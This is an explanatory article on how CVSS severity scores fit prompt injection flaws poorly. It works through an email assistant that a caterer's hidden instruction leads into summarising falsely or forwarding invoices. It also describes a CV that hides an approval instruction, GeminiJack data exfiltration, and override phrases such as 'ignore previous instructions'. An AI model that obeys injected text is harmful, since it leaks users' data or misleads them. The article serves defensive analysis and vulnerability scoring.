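# CVSS and Prompt Injection: Why Severity Scores Fit Language-Driven AI Systems Poorly

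## How CVSS produces a score, and what prompt injection is

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) is an open standard for rating the severity of flaws in software, hardware and firmware on a scale from 0 to 10. An analyst describes a flaw by choosing among fixed answers to a short list of questions, such as how an attacker reaches the flaw, whether the attacker needs an account, whether a victim has to do something, and how much data the attacker can then read or change. A public procedure turns the answers into a score. Security teams use the score to compare different kinds of flaws and decide which to repair first.

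Prompt injection is an attack on systems that contain a language model, a program that produces text by continuing the text it receives. The attacker writes a passage that the model follows as an instruction, although neither the developer nor the user of the system intended that. Vendors now give CVSS scores to these flaws, as they do to any others. But several of the fixed answers that CVSS offers fit these flaws badly, so two careful analysts can reach quite different scores for the same attack.

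### Who publishes the standard and who does the scoring

CVSS began in 2003, when a US government advisory council commissioned a group of security experts to design a common way of rating vulnerabilities. FIRST, the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, took over the system in 2005 and released version 1.0 that year, version 2.0 in 2007, version 3.0 in 2015 and version 3.1 in 2019. *Measuring the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Base Score Equation* (Mell, Spring and colleagues, 2022) recounts this history. FIRST published the current edition, *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0*, on 1 November 2023. Versions 3.1 and 4.0 are both in use.

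FIRST, a US non-profit organisation, lets anyone use CVSS for free, provided that anyone who publishes a score also publishes its vector, the string of answers behind it. Part of a vector might read AV:N/AC:L/PR:N/UI:N, with an abbreviation for each question and a letter for its answer. In contested cases, the vector is more useful than the score because readers can point to the specific answer they dispute.

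The organisation that maintains the flawed product, or someone working on its behalf, usually provides the first score. This score often accompanies a CVE record, the public entry that gives a known vulnerability its identifier. MITRE, which maintains the CVE programme, assigns these identifiers along with authorised vendors and researchers called CVE Numbering Authorities. The National Vulnerability Database (NVD), run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), may provide a second score.

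That second score has become less common. Until 15 April 2026, NIST's analysts added their own score to every CVE record, even if the submitter had already supplied one. NIST ended this practice because submissions had grown by 263% between 2020 and 2025 and the analysts could not keep up, even though they processed nearly 42,000 records in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year (NIST, 2026). Under the current rules, set out in NIST's *CVEs and the NVD Process*, analysts score a record if it has no score yet and belongs to the smaller group of records they now cover. They may also step in when they notice a score that the CVSS guidelines or the public facts do not support, and anyone may ask them to. A vendor's reading of an ambiguous question is therefore more likely than before to be the only one on record.

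Analysts outside the vendor also have less information. According to NIST's *Vulnerability Metrics*, NVD analysts assume the worst case when a vendor withholds details, and they score a flaw 10.0 if the vendor discloses nothing about it.

### The Base metrics in version 3.1

Most CVSS scores in circulation are Base scores. A Base score covers only the intrinsic properties of a flaw, which stay the same over time and across customers, and it assumes a reasonable worst case. The scorer assumes that the attacker already knows the target well, including its default defences. If the attack works only in a particular configuration, the scorer assumes the target is configured that way.

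CVSS version 3.1 has eight questions, called Base metrics. Four of them concern how hard the flaw is to exploit.

- Attack Vector (AV) is the position from which the attacker can exploit the flaw. The values run from Network, which includes the whole internet, through Adjacent (the same local network or Bluetooth range) and Local (access to the machine itself, or a victim who opens a malicious file on it) to Physical.
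- Attack Complexity (AC) is Low if the attacker can expect "repeatable success". It is High if success depends on conditions beyond the attacker's control, so that the attacker must first put in some measurable effort.
- Privileges Required (PR) is the level of access the attacker needs beforehand: None, Low for an ordinary user's account, High for something like an administrator's.
- User Interaction (UI) is Required if some person other than the attacker must take part before the attack can succeed, and None otherwise.

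Scope (S) depends on security authorities, FIRST's term for the mechanisms that decide who may use each resource on a computer, such as an application, an operating system or a sandbox. Scope is Changed if the flaw lets an attacker affect resources under a different authority from the one that governs the flawed component, and Unchanged otherwise.

The remaining three metrics describe the damage, and each takes the value High, Low or None. Confidentiality (C) covers secret information that the attacker gets to read. Integrity (I) covers the loss of trustworthiness in data, typically because the attacker can alter it. Availability (A) covers the loss of access to the system itself, as when a service slows down or stops. A partial loss can still rate High if its consequence is direct and serious, and FIRST gives the example of an attacker who obtains a single administrator's password. The scorer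 counts only the impact that the attack adds. If the attacker could already read a set of files and now gains the power to change them, the scorer records an impact on Integrity but none on Confidentiality.

### From answers to a number

In version 3.1 each answer has a numerical weight.

| Metric | Weights |
|---|---|
| Attack Vector | 0.85 for Network, 0.62 for Adjacent, 0.55 for Local, 0.2 for Physical |
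| Attack Complexity | 0.77 for Low, 0.44 for High |
| Privileges Required | 0.85 for None, 0.62 for Low (0.68 if Scope is Changed), 0.27 for High (0.5 if Scope is Changed) |
| User Interaction | 0.85 for None, 0.62 for Required |
| Confidentiality, Integrity, Availability | 0.56 for High, 0.22 for Low, 0 for None |

Scope has no weight of its own. It selects between two variants of the formula:

- ISS = 1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A)
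- Impact = 6.42 × ISS if Scope is Unchanged
- Impact = 7.52 × (ISS − 0.029) − 3.25 × (ISS − 0.02)^15 if Scope is Changed
- Exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI
- Base score = Roundup(Impact + Exploitability) if Scope is Unchanged
- Base score = Roundup(1.08 × (Impact + Exploitability)) if Scope is Changed

ISS stands for Impact Sub-Score. The total cannot exceed 10, and if Impact is zero or less, the Base score is 0. Roundup rounds up to one decimal place, so 4.02 becomes 4.1 and 4.00 stays 4.0.

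Suppose a home router has an ordinary flaw in its web page for checking the connection. The page passes any address it receives to the router's operating system without inspecting it, so anyone on the internet can add a command after the address and make the router run it with full privileges. The attacker works over the network (AV:N), succeeds every time (AC:L), and needs no account (PR:N) or help from the owner (UI:N). The harm stays within the router (S:U), where the attacker can read everything, change everything and switch the device off (C:H/I:H/A:H).

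Each of the three impact weights is 0.56, so ISS = 1 − 0.44 × 0.44 × 0.44 = 0.915, and Impact = 6.42 × 0.915 = 5.87. Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89. Impact and Exploitability add up to 9.76, which rounds up to 9.8. FIRST rates scores from 0.1 to 3.9 as Low, 4.0 to 6.9 as Medium, 7.0 to 8.9 as High and 9.0 or above as Critical, so the router flaw is Critical. Its vector is one of the four that Mell and colleagues list as the most frequent in the NVD.

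Changing a single answer can change the severity rating, even when the damage stays the same. If the owner first had to click a link, User Interaction would be Required and the score would fall to 8.8. If instead the attack depended on conditions outside the attacker's control, Attack Complexity would be High and the score would be 8.1. Either change would move the flaw from Critical to High, and both together would lower the score to 7.5.

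FIRST gives no individual reasons for these constants or for the fifteenth power, and there may be none. Mell and colleagues describe the formula's development in 2014 and 2015. Members of FIRST's special interest group for CVSS described a set of real vulnerabilities as vectors and used their own judgement to give each a severity label. Hired mathematicians then looked for an equation that would put each vector in the right score range. They did not quite succeed, and FIRST accepts scores up to half a point outside the intended range.

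The equation is fitted to expert opinion, and Mell and colleagues tested how closely it matches that opinion. They took 66 vectors that cover 90% of the vulnerabilities in the NVD and had twelve members of the special interest group rank them by comparing two at a time. They then looked at scoring systems that agree completely with the experts' combined ranking and found the one closest to the official scores. The official scores differed from it by 0.13 points on average and by 0.40 at most.

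That is a good result for the arithmetic, but it covers only the step from vector to score. The experts in the study compared finished vectors and were not asked to assign a vector to a flaw, which is the step where prompt injection causes trouble. The benchmark was also the opinion of the people who maintain CVSS, so the study cannot show whether a flaw scored 9.8 does more harm than one scored 8.1.

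### What version 4.0 changed

Version 4.0 keeps the 0-to-10 scale and the verbal ratings but has eleven Base metrics in place of eight.

| | Version 3.1 | Version 4.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Obstacles to the attack | Attack Complexity | Attack Complexity and Attack Requirements |
| User Interaction | None, Required | None, Passive, Active |
| Harm beyond the flawed system | Scope: Unchanged or Changed | Separate impact metrics for subsequent systems |
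| Damage | One set of C, I, A | Two sets: VC, VI, VA and SC, SI, SA |
| Calculation | Formula with weights | Lookup table from expert rankings, with interpolation |

Attack Complexity now covers only deliberate defences the attacker must get around, such as randomised memory addresses or a secret key the attacker must first obtain. The new metric Attack Requirements (AT) covers conditions that arise naturally from the way a system runs. FIRST's main example is a race condition, in which the attack succeeds only if two events happen in the right order, so the attacker may have to try several times.

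User Interaction now has a middle value, Passive, which applies if the victim does something ordinary, such as visiting a web page that an attacker has altered. The value is Active if the victim consciously does something specific, such as dismissing a security warning.

CVSS v4.0 replaces the Scope metric with two sets of impact ratings, one for the vulnerable system, which contains the flaw, and one for any subsequent system harmed through it. FIRST defines a system as a body of computing logic with a coherent purpose and its own security policies. A database that serves only one smart speaker counts as part of that speaker, so if the speaker has the flaw, damage to the database is damage to the vulnerable system. The boundary is easy to draw for a home router but more open to argument for an assistant that reads from a mailbox, a calendar and a shared drive.

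Version 4.0 also drops the weights. It allows about 15 million different vectors once the optional metrics are included, far too many for experts to judge one by one, so FIRST's group sorted them into 270 sets of comparable severity. Attack Vector, Privileges Required and User Interaction together have three levels, and the two obstacle metrics together have two. Damage to the vulnerable system, combined with how much the customer depends on that system, has five. Damage to subsequent systems and the state of known exploits have three each. Multiplying the levels gives 3 × 2 × 5 × 3 × 3 = 270 sets.

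Experts compared vectors representing the sets, and the group used their comparisons to rank the sets from least to most severe. The group then used further expert opinion to set the boundaries between Low, Medium, High and Critical, aiming to align them with version 3. Finally, it distributed the sets across the available scores in each band and published the result as a table.

A flaw's score starts from the score of its set, which is the score of the most severe vectors in that set. A milder vector loses a fraction of a point, in proportion to its distance from the top of the set and to the gap between that set and the next ones down. The router flaw gets the full score of its set, 9.3. This is half a point lower than its version 3.1 score, which is a reason not to compare scores across versions.

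### Severity is not risk

A Base score of 9.8 means that the flaw is serious if someone exploits it under reasonable worst-case assumptions. The score doesn't measure how likely anyone is to exploit the flaw or what a particular owner would lose. The router scores 9.8 whether it is unplugged in a cupboard or connecting a hospital's network to the internet.

FIRST states in its *User Guide* for version 3.1 that CVSS measures severity and that nobody should use it alone to assess risk. NIST likewise states that "CVSS is not a measure of risk." FIRST's specifications leave out factors such as the number of customers a flaw affects, the money they would lose and any threat to life or property, and FIRST advises organisations to weigh these themselves. Optional Threat and Environmental metrics let a customer adjust the Base score for known attacks and local conditions. The version 4.0 specification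 adds a rule that a score from Base metrics alone should be labelled CVSS-B, so that nobody mistakes it for a fuller assessment.

In practice, people sometimes treat CVSS severity scores as measures of risk. NIST says CVSS is commonly used to rate the flaws an organisation discovers on its own systems and to help rank repairs. A team that ranks its repairs by Base score alone is treating severity as risk, even if it doesn't mean to. Some official rules have done this explicitly. Risk Based Prioritization's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS)*, a page of an online guide, quotes a scanning requirement from FedRAMP, the US government's programme for assessing cloud services, which makes the version 3 Base score the "original risk rating" of any flaw that has one. A poor score for a prompt injection flaw can therefore do harm even if CVSS was never meant to measure risk, because people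 act on the scores.

### Prompt injection

A language model works on one sequence of text, which the software around it assembles from several sources. The developer supplies system instructions that describe the assistant's job and its limits, and the user normally never sees them. The user supplies a request. If the request concerns a document, a web page or an email, the software fetches that and inserts its text too. Markers show where each part begins and ends, but they are also part of the sequence. The model processes the whole sequence, computes a likely next fragment of text, appends it, and repeats until the answer is complete.

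Developers train models to give system instructions priority over the user's requests and to treat fetched documents as material to work on. This training makes a model less likely to obey an instruction in a document, but the model still processes that instruction because it has to read the document to summarise it.

Suppose Maria has an email assistant. The developer's system instructions are to help her with her correspondence and to be brief. She asks for a summary of a message from a caterer. The message contains a price for sandwiches, a delivery time and, near the bottom, an instruction that any assistant summarising the email should end with the word "pineapple". The software puts the developer's instructions, Maria's request and the caterer's message into one sequence. The assistant's summary gives the price and the delivery time, and ends with "pineapple".

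This is indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker places the text in content that the model reads later. The caterer had no account on Maria's assistant and only had to send an email. A web page or shared document would also have worked. In direct prompt injection, the attacker types the text into the system, as when a visitor to a shop's chatbot tells it to ignore its instructions and print them out. Direct injection overlaps with jailbreaking, in which a user tries to get a model to produce output that its safeguards should block.

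A stray mention of a fruit is harmless, but many assistants are now agents, which means the model has tools to search a mailbox, open files or send messages. The line at the bottom of the email could then be an instruction to find last month's invoices and forward them to the caterer, and it would reach the model by the same route.

Even the harmless version is awkward to score. An analyst who sees no damage in the extra word sets all three impact metrics to None, and the version 3.1 formula gives 0. By the CVE programme's definition, there would then be no vulnerability to record. Another analyst might choose Low for Integrity because an outsider has altered a text Maria relies on. If the other metrics are set as they were for the router, the score is then 5.3, or 4.3 if Maria's request for a summary counts as user interaction, which is disputed.

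## What counts as the vulnerability when data and instructions are both text

A CVSS vector describes one flaw, so an analyst has to decide what the flaw is before scoring it. This is easy for the home router, because one piece of code passes an unchecked address to the operating system. It is harder for Maria's email assistant, because each part does roughly what its developer built it to do. If the caterer's message asks for last month's invoices, the model follows the instruction, and the surrounding software searches the mailbox and sends them.

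The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) define a vulnerability as an instance of one or more weaknesses in a product that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. Two problems normally count as separate vulnerabilities if a vendor can fix each without fixing the other. Identifying a vulnerability therefore requires deciding what would fix it, which is disputed for prompt injection.

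### SQL injection and the guarantee that models lack

Security engineers often treat prompt injection as a new form of SQL injection, which they have long known how to prevent. SQL is a language in which programs query databases. Suppose a shop's website looks up orders by pasting whatever name a visitor types into a query:

`SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = 'Maria'`

A visitor who types `' OR '1'='1` instead of a name produces this:

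`SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = '' OR '1'='1'`

The second condition is true for every row, so the database returns everybody's orders. The visitor supplied data, and the database executed part of it as an instruction.

The remedy is a parameterised query. The website sends the query with a placeholder for the name, and sends the name separately as a value that cannot change the query's structure. If the visitor types the same characters again, the database looks for a customer with that name and finds nobody. This works for every possible input, including new kinds of attack. It also shows that the flaw was in the line of the website's code that joined the name to the query.

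In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), David C calls the comparison with SQL injection dangerous because it leads engineers to expect a similar fix. A language model has no equivalent of SQL's placeholder, because all its text arrives as one sequence. Markers, training and filters that look for injected instructions make an attack less likely to succeed. But the model learned to follow the markers from examples, so there is no guarantee that it will follow them when it processes the next email.

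People also want different things from the two systems. A customer's name should never alter a database query. But Maria may well ask her assistant to fill in the caterer's order form by following the directions in his email, and then the email has to affect what the model does. The boundary between data and instructions depends on what she meant, so even a model with two physically separate inputs would need some judgement to find it.

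David C prefers to describe the model as a confused deputy, the security term for a privileged program that an attacker tricks into using its privileges for them. Engineers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he considers language models "inherently confusable" and thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever mitigate prompt injection as completely as parameterised queries mitigate SQL injection.

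In *CWE-1427*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, MITRE is more optimistic and rates sanitising user input as highly effective. In its example, a program takes the identifiers of two weaknesses and asks a chatbot to explain the difference between them. An attacker adds a request for a pirate's poem about parrots after the second identifier. MITRE's fix is to accept only the letters "CWE-" followed by digits. This stops the attack because valid identifiers have a rigid form, which an email from a caterer, for example, lacks. The high rating therefore seems right for narrow inputs but much too generous for ordinary prose.

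### The model, the application or the missing check

One candidate for the vulnerability is the model's tendency to follow instructions it finds in documents. This tendency is the closest thing to a root cause, because without it the caterer's line would have no effect.

NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues against assigning the vulnerability to the model. It asks whether the model has failed at its intended function in a way that violates a security property, and whether the problem is specific enough to that model for a CVE identifier to help anyone repair it. Its answer to both is almost always no. The argument about specificity is strong, because if every language model is open to prompt injection to some degree, a record against one of them gives that model's users little they can act on. The argument about function is weaker, because developers deliberately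 train models to disregard instructions in documents, so a model that follows one has failed at something its developer intended.

NVIDIA also uses an SQL analogy, in which an attacker extracts data from a database through a carelessly built website. The database is working as designed, and the fault lies with the website. That is true, but the website's developer could have used parameterised queries, while the developer of Maria's assistant had no equivalent. If the application is at fault, the error must be something other than how it assembled the text.

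The most obvious candidate for the vulnerability is the combination of three things the application gives the model: text from strangers, access to private data, and a means of sending that data out. If the assistant reads strangers' emails but can't open Maria's mailbox, it has no invoices to leak, and if it can open the mailbox but reads only what she types, it never receives the caterer's instruction. On this view, the fix is to remove at least one of the three.

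The strongest reply to this pessimism about models is that a system can be safe even if its model follows malicious instructions, provided that ordinary code limits what the model can do. David C recommends such limits over attempts to keep malicious text out. He quotes a rule from a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, under which a model's privileges drop to those of any party whose information it is processing. The caterer has no right to search Maria's mailbox, so the software withdraws the search and send tools while the assistant reads his email, and the assistant can't carry out the instruction to forward invoices. Like the protection from a parameterised query, this limit holds however the attack is worded. The guarantee covers only what the system does, and the model may still misread the email.

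These limits make the assistant less convenient, since many people want one so that it can read a message and act on it in one go. The limits also don't protect the summary itself, which the caterer can still distort. David C advises that if a system's security cannot tolerate the remaining risk, it may not be a good use for a language model.

The last candidate is the missing check on the model's output. Before sending anything, the software could compare the recipient with Maria's contacts, or show her the message and wait for her approval. Such a check appeals to an analyst because it is something concrete that a program either has or lacks. But an agent can act in many ways, and each needs its own check. If the checker is a second language model that judges whether the first one's output looks safe, the attacker's text may mislead it too.

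The CVE Program's rule for products that are vulnerable because they use another product's functionality fits this dispute well. If there is a secure way to use the functionality, each product that uses it insecurely gets its own identifier; otherwise, the underlying problem gets a single identifier. Someone who defines secure use as reliably separating data from instructions will conclude that no secure way exists and place the vulnerability in the model. Someone who also counts withholding the mailbox tools as secure use will place it in the application. When an authority is uncertain, the rule favours a separate identifier for each implementation, so in practice it tends to place the vulnerability in the application. When an AI working group of the CVE Board (2025) presented a draft playbook covering prompt injection, it likewise stressed that most problems arise in applications of models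 rather than in the models themselves.

The choice of what counts as the vulnerability affects the score, because CVSS 4.0 rates damage to the vulnerable system separately from damage to other systems.

### How the weakness catalogue classifies prompt injection

MITRE's Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) lists the kinds of mistakes that lead to flaws, and a CVE record usually cites one or more of its categories. At least four categories could apply to the stolen invoices.

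| Category | The mistake | In Maria's assistant |
|---|---|---|
| CWE-1427 | Building a prompt so that the model fails to tell user input from the developer's directives | The caterer's email enters the same sequence as the developer's instructions |
| CWE-349 | Accepting extraneous untrusted data along with trusted data | The software handles a stranger's email like Maria's own notes |
| CWE-250 | Running an operation with more privilege than it needs | A request for a summary runs with the power to search and send mail |
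| CWE-1426 | Failing to validate a generative model's output against policy | The software sends what the model wrote without checking the recipient |

MITRE lists prompt injection as CWE-1427, "Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting". The entry sits under the general category for command injection, which also covers the router flaw, so the catalogue builds in the analogy that David C warns against. Neutralising input makes sense for a router, where the software can strip out the few special characters that separate commands, but in an email any ordinary sentence can carry the instruction.

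MITRE seems aware that prompt injection is hard to classify. It advises that when the core concern is third-party text that the product should not have trusted, as in indirect prompt injection, the root cause might be a different weakness. The category named for prompt injection may therefore be the wrong one for the most worrying form of the attack. MITRE's *Weaknesses Related to AI/ML Products*, an April 2026 view of the catalogue, notes that it is still difficult to distinguish common attacks on AI from the underlying weaknesses. It also plays down the distinction between control and data. The catalogue defines most weaknesses by insecure behaviour, whether bad code or learned patterns produced it. That is reasonable for a catalogue, but a vendor can't learn from it which part to repair.

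Analysts can cite several categories for the same vulnerability. As of November 2026, *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, a page from CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, lists 29 records under CWE-1427. One of them, for a program called DeepSeek-Reasonix, is also classified under CWE-349.

### Microsoft's test

One can also define the vulnerability by how far the attacker changed the model's behaviour, without settling where the vulnerability is located. Microsoft's *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* (2023) counts the ability to put text into a prompt as a vulnerability only if the text can substantially change the model's behaviour. Injecting a command that makes the model perform "a completely different task" qualifies, but injecting irrelevant information does not. Microsoft treats the problem as out of scope if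 only the attacker sees the manipulated response. It assigns higher severity if other users see the response, or if someone uses it to make decisions that affect those users.

Scoring gives sensible results in the easy cases. If the caterer mentions that his daughter has started school and the summary repeats it, he has injected an irrelevant sentence and there is nothing to score. If his email makes the assistant search for invoices and send them to him, the task has changed completely. An analyst who rates that loss High for Confidentiality, counts no other damage and sets the remaining metrics as they were for the router gets a score of 7.5 in CVSS 3.1.

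A biased summary is harder to classify. Suppose a line in small print instructs any assistant to leave out the cancellation fee and describe the price as the best in town. The assistant still produces the summary Maria asked for, at the usual length, so it has not performed a completely different task. Yet she may sign a contract because of the summary, and under Microsoft's severity rule, a response that misleads another user is worse than one that only the attacker sees. The analyst has to decide whether the change was "substantial", but the test gives examples only of the two extremes. The flaw scores 5.3 if the change was substantial and the impact on Integrity is Low, but gets no score if the change was not substantial.

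An example from David C suggests that the test should not be read strictly. A recruiter's system uses a model to check whether a CV meets the requirements, and a candidate hides an instruction in the CV to approve it for interview. The task is unchanged and the output may differ by one word, but that word is all the recruiter wanted from the system. The test works better if "behaviour" includes the result of a task as well as the choice of task.

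Microsoft has a related category for valid inputs that an attacker has altered to make a model give incorrect outputs, mainly in decision-making systems. The alteration must consistently cause incorrect outputs and have a demonstrable security impact. The doctored CV could meet those conditions, but the caterer's summary might not, because it can mislead Maria without containing a false sentence. Even without an injection, an email that boasts about its prices may produce a flattering summary.

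### Which prompt injections get a CVE record

The rules that the CVE Program put into effect in August 2026 do not exclude prompt injection. Numbering authorities may not use the type of technology, including artificial intelligence, as the sole basis for deciding whether to assign an identifier. The behaviour must have a security impact, such as giving an attacker more access. If an authority cannot reach a clear decision after a good-faith effort, it should err on the side of assigning an identifier, so that people can discuss the problem under a common name.

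Authorities should also count a default setting as a vulnerability if it produces surprising security behaviour or allows direct exploitation, but not a well-documented change that an authorised user makes. If Maria's assistant comes with access to her whole mailbox, the dangerous combination is probably the vendor's flaw. If she turned on that access herself after reading a clear warning, the same attack may not qualify.

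Vendors further narrow what counts as a vulnerability. Under OpenAI's (2025) policy for its own products, jailbreaks and other problems of model behaviour are out of scope, and the company generally reserves no identifier for flaws on its own servers. This makes some sense, because customers cannot install patches on those servers. But a prompt injection flaw in a hosted assistant may then appear and be fixed without a public record or a published CVSS vector.

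Other numbering authorities publish records for milder cases. In November 2026 the security company VulnCheck published one for REMS, a monitoring product whose chat assistant revealed its hidden system instructions when a logged-in user told it to ignore its rules. VulnCheck scored the flaw 4.3 under CVSS version 3.1, according to CIRCL. The attacker is the user, who obtains instructions that would help with further attacks. Any count of prompt injection records therefore depends on the policies of numbering authorities as well as the number of flaws.

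### What "fixed" means

In a fixed version of the router, the web page no longer passes commands to the operating system. For prompt injection, "fixed" can describe repairs that differ greatly in strength.

The weakest fix is to block a wording. A vendor might reject any email containing "ignore previous instructions", but David C points out that there are infinitely many ways to rephrase an attack. Suppose the caterer rewrites his line and gets the invoices again. Under the CVE Program's rules, bypassing an inherently imperfect detection technique should not count as a vulnerability unless the technique is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation has a specific flaw. Another rule lets an authority treat what remains after an incomplete fix as a new vulnerability, under a new or existing identifier. The vendor can call the filter imperfect detection and publish nothing, while the researcher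 who found the new wording calls it an incomplete fix. A list of forbidden phrases looks close to fundamentally ineffective, which supports the researcher's case. But the authority decides, and it is often the vendor.

Blocking a route by which data leaves is a more durable fix. If the software refuses to send mail to strangers, the caterer can't get the invoices out by email however he rewords his instruction. But the model still follows the instruction, and he may find another route, such as a link in the summary that contains the invoice figures and sends them to him when Maria clicks it. Since a vendor can block each route separately, each may get its own record and score, even though the model's behaviour is the same.

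A fix can also remove the combination of components that made an attack possible. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection tags along as GenAI enters daily government use*, a news report on a paper by the Center for Internet Security, describes an attack called GeminiJack. Attackers placed instructions in company documents or calendar entries, and when a search retrieved them, the system sent data to an outside server. Google responded by separating two products, Vertex AI Search and Gemini Enterprise. Such a change limits what an injected instruction can reach, whatever its wording, but it is no reason to think the model now ignores such instructions.

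Some flaws are narrow enough for an ordinary fix. GCVE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, a page in a public vulnerability database, includes a record for Eclipse Theia, a platform for building programming tools. Before version 1.71.0, Theia automatically loaded prompt templates from any project a programmer opened, and those templates could override the AI agent's system instructions. An attacker only had to share a project containing such a template. The application unnecessarily treated a stranger's text as its own instructions, and its developers could stop that without changing the model. An instruction hidden in one of the project's other files could still mislead an agent that reads it, but that would be a separate flaw requiring a different fix.

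## User interaction and attack vector when an assistant reads the attacker's text

The attack on Theia works only after a programmer opens the attacker's project, and the caterer's instruction does nothing until Maria's assistant reads his email. In CVSS, the User Interaction metric records the victim's part in an attack, and Attack Vector records the position the attacker works from. Both are easy to score when a person opens a file and a program reads it, but harder when a person asks a question and the assistant chooses what to read.

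### What counts as interaction

CVSS 3.1 allows only None and Required for User Interaction, and the value is Required if a user must "take some action before the vulnerability can be exploited". FIRST's example is an attack that works only while an administrator is installing an application.

Version 4.0 has three values, which FIRST defines in terms of the user and the attacker's payload (for prompt injection, the injected text).

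- None: the attacker can exploit the system without interaction from any human user other than the attacker.
- Passive: the targeted user must have limited interaction with both the vulnerable system and the payload. FIRST calls this interaction "involuntary", and the user does not actively subvert any protection.
- Active: the targeted user must perform "specific, conscious interactions" with the system and the payload, or must actively subvert a protection.

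Both versions introduce the metric as a requirement for a human user to participate, but add in brackets that the participant may be a "user-initiated process", a phrase FIRST doesn't define. Read literally, it could cover nearly all software, since even a home router runs because someone switched it on. A more workable reading limits it to processes that a person starts after the attacker has set up the attack. That fits one of FIRST's examples of Passive, in which someone runs an application that calls a malicious program planted on the machine.

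### Five ways the text can reach the model

In each case below, the caterer's text makes the assistant send him Maria's invoices. The values are those that seem to fit FIRST's wording best.

| What happens | Version 3.1 | Version 4.0 |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant sorts new mail every ten minutes and reads the caterer's email while Maria is asleep | None | None |
| Maria asks when her dentist's appointment is, and the assistant's search also retrieves the caterer's email | Required, but disputed | Passive, but disputed |
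| Maria asks for a summary of the caterer's document | Required | Passive |
| Maria copies the caterer's text and pastes it into the assistant | Required | Active |
| The assistant proposes to send the invoices and Maria clicks "approve" | Required | Active |

The scheduled assistant is the clearest case. Maria set up the schedule, but she did so before the attack and does nothing during it.

Passive seems to fit the summary better than Active, because summarising a document is an ordinary use of an assistant and Maria has no idea that the caterer's document contains an instruction. She does pick out the document herself, which might suggest Active, and one of FIRST's examples of Active is importing a file into a vulnerable system "in a specific manner". Active may be the better fit if the attack depends on her loading the document in some unusual way.

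Pasting resembles another of FIRST's examples of Active, in which a victim submits a specific string to a web application. But if Maria writes the malicious text herself to get around the assistant's rules, she is the attacker, and the value is None because nobody else takes part.

Approving the action counts as Active user interaction because FIRST lists accepting a prompt or security warning as an example. The metric doesn't measure how good the prompt is. Maria may have clicked "approve" forty times that morning, or the model may have described the message as a routine reply. The value also may not hold for every customer. If the attack needs a setting that approves actions automatically, the analyst should assume under CVSS that it is on. The value then depends on how the text reached the assistant.

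For the invoices, setting User Interaction to None gives a score of 7.5 in version 3.1, while Required gives 6.5, which lowers the severity from High to Medium. In version 4.0, None gives 8.7 and Passive gives 7.1, if the analyst counts the mailbox as part of the vulnerable system and records no other damage.

### Ordinary use and stored cross-site scripting

One argument for scoring User Interaction as None in the dentist example is that the metric is meant to separate attacks that succeed solely at the attacker's will from those that need someone else to participate. People ask their assistants questions all day, so the caterer only has to wait, and he can improve his chances by filling the bottom of his email with words that people often search for. The wording of version 4.0 also supports None, because it defines a Passive user as one who interacts with the payload as well as the system.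 In this example only the assistant handles the payload, since Maria never opens the caterer's email and may not know that it exists.

This argument conflicts with how FIRST classifies an older, very similar attack, stored cross-site scripting. An attacker posts a comment containing a script on a forum, the forum saves it, and the browser of anyone who opens the page runs the script. The visitor does nothing unusual and never sees the script, and on a popular forum the attacker can be nearly certain that somebody will open the page. FIRST nevertheless lists most stored cross-site scripting as Passive, so neither ordinary use nor near certainty is enough for a User Interaction value of None.

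NVD analysts have reasoned similarly under version 3.1. NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for Wordfence* (2025) compares their scores with those of Wordfence, a company that handles flaws in WordPress plug-ins. For CVE-2024-1357, Wordfence set User Interaction to None, while the NVD set it to Required, citing "Internet browsing, Link clicking and/or file interaction identified".

The analogy is imperfect because a forum visitor chooses the page that carries the script, whereas Maria asked about her dentist and the search software chose the caterer's email. But another of FIRST's examples of Passive covers someone whose application sends traffic over a compromised network. That person hasn't chosen anything malicious either, and has only used a program when it was dangerous to do so. Maria's contact with the payload was involuntary in much the same way, even though she chose to ask the question.

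Passive is therefore the better value for User Interaction in version 4.0. In version 3.1, the literal answer is Required, since asking a question is "some action". This is less satisfying because Maria's question then lowers the score by the same amount as dismissing a security warning would. An analyst may choose None to avoid that. The published version 3.1 vector for EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, sets User Interaction to None.

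### Whether the agent can be the deceived user

Prompt injection resembles a trick played on a person. If the caterer wrote to a human secretary and talked her into forwarding the invoices, that would be social engineering. Maria started the assistant, and it reads her mail, uses her permissions and acts in her place. One could argue that the assistant is a "user-initiated process" and that its participation makes User Interaction Required.

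FIRST's definitions count against treating the assistant as a user. Its *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 User Guide* (2023) defines a user as "An authorized human person", and version 4.0 defines a User Interaction value of None as the absence of interaction from any human user. An older form of the metric left more room because it referred only to "a user". That form appears in *User Interaction*, a page from CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates vulnerability disclosure.

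Counting the agent as the user would also produce perverse scores. Every indirect prompt injection would require user interaction, including the one that happens while Maria is asleep. A vendor could replace the person who approves outgoing mail with a second model and keep the lower score, although the attacker would no longer have to get past a human. It makes more sense to treat the agent as part of the vulnerable system. The analyst is then scoring the agent's tendency to be misled, and can't also count it as an obstacle to the attack.

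### Where the attacker is when the attack is a document

CVSS scores the attack vector by how the data gets into the vulnerable system. Some attacks from far away therefore count as Local, including those in which the attacker tricks a user into opening a malicious document. The caterer could be anywhere in the world, but that alone doesn't make his attack vector Network.

The version 4.0 *User Guide* explains the distinction with a web browser. If the browser downloads a malicious office document, saves it and opens it in a flawed word processor, the vector is Local, because the word processor only read a file from the disk. If the flaw is in the browser itself, the vector is Network, because the vulnerable system received the malicious data over the network. FIRST also advises choosing Network whenever an attack needs a network connection to succeed, even if it starts on the machine, as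 when an attacker tricks a local program into sending sensitive data to a server.

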